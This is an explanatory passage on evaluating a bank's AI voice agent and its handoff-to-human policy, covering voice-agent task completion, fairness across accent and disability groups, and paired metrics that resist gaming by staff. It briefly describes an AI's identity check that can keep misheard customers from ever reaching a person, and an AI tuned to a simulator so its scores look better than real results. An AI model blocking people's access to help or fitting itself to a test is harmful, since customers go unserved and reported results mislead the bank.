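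Voice agents can fail in more ways than text agents. *τ-Voice* (2026) tested voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI with background noise, varied accents and realistic turn-taking. They completed 26–38% of tasks, less than half the rate of the best text agents. In one of the paper's examples, an agent mishears a customer's name, so the identity check fails. If the bank's AI requires that check before any transfer, a customer with an unfamiliar accent may never reach a person who could understand them. Staff can do the identity check after the transfer instead.

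The 1% test is too small to compare such groups. If 4% of customers have an accent that the system often misrecognises, the test would include only 120 of them after 30 days, and the standard error for their resolution rate would be nearly 3 points. If the bank offered a person to a random quarter of this group, the test would include 100 of them a day and the standard error would fall to about 0.6 points. The bank would have to give these extra customers less weight when it calculates the overall result.

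The bank also has to know who belongs to each group. Language settings and dates of birth are already on file. Guessing a disability from someone's voice would be intrusive and often wrong, so the bank should ask about disability in an optional question on the follow-up survey and pay disabled people to test the service before launch. For each group, it should compare how many customers reached a person, how many attempts that took, how long they waited, whether their problem was solved, and how often any detector for faked triggers wrongly flagged its members.

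### Measures that are hard to game together

A team under pressure could improve any one of these results without improving the service.

| Measure | How a team could game it | What to check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed resolutions | Ask only customers who seem happy. | Resolution in a random follow-up sample |
| Repeat contacts | Make it harder to contact the bank again. | Abandoned contacts and complaints |
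| Needless handoffs | Transfer fewer people. | Unsolved problems left with the AI |
| Gain in the 1% test | Hide the offer, so that few accept and the gain looks small. | Share who accepted, and how long they waited |
| Simulated-customer scores | Tune the AI to the simulator. | Results with real customers |
| Gap between groups | Make the service worse for the group that does best. | Each group's own resolution rate |

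T-Tech's replays show why a low error rate should be read alongside the share of customers answered. Stoianov and colleagues trained one version of the model on selected examples from GPT-5.5. It made errors in 13.6% of its answers, compared with 17.5% for GPT-5.5, but answered only 60.2% of customers, compared with 71.7% for GPT-5.5.

The most useful pair of measures for a handoff policy is needless handoffs and unsolved problems left with the AI. The first three rows below use the bank's existing detector at different settings. The fourth uses a better detector that flags 80% of hard contacts and 2% of routine ones.

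| Illustrative figures, per day | Needless handoffs | Unsolved problems left with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Less sensitive | 520 | 1,400 |
| Baseline | 960 | 960 |
| More sensitive | 1,520 | 730 |
| Better detector | 850 | 760 |

Changing the threshold lowers one number and raises the other. If both fall while the AI and the mix of contacts stay the same, the AI must be solving more problems itself and staff must be receiving more of those it can't solve, so the bank resolves more cases overall.

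If a new model let the bank's AI solve 60% of hard contacts instead of 30%, unsolved problems left with the AI would fall to about 690. But needless handoffs would rise to about 1,590, because the old detector would still transfer people whom the new AI could help. A jump in needless handoffs after an upgrade may therefore just mean that the bank needs to reset its threshold.

A bank should also report its average wait alongside the share of customers who asked for a person and reached one, because it can shorten the wait by dropping people from the queue. Keeping everyone in the queue raises that share but lengthens the wait. To improve both, the bank has to add staff, work faster or reduce the number of people who need help. It can check whether staff are just rushing by tracking the resolution rate after transfer.

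Both numbers in a pair can still fall if the team labels cases dishonestly or drives customers away. The bank should have people with no containment target choose the follow-up sample and label the cases. It should also track total contacts. If missing payments are as common as before but fewer customers get in touch about them, some customers have probably given up.
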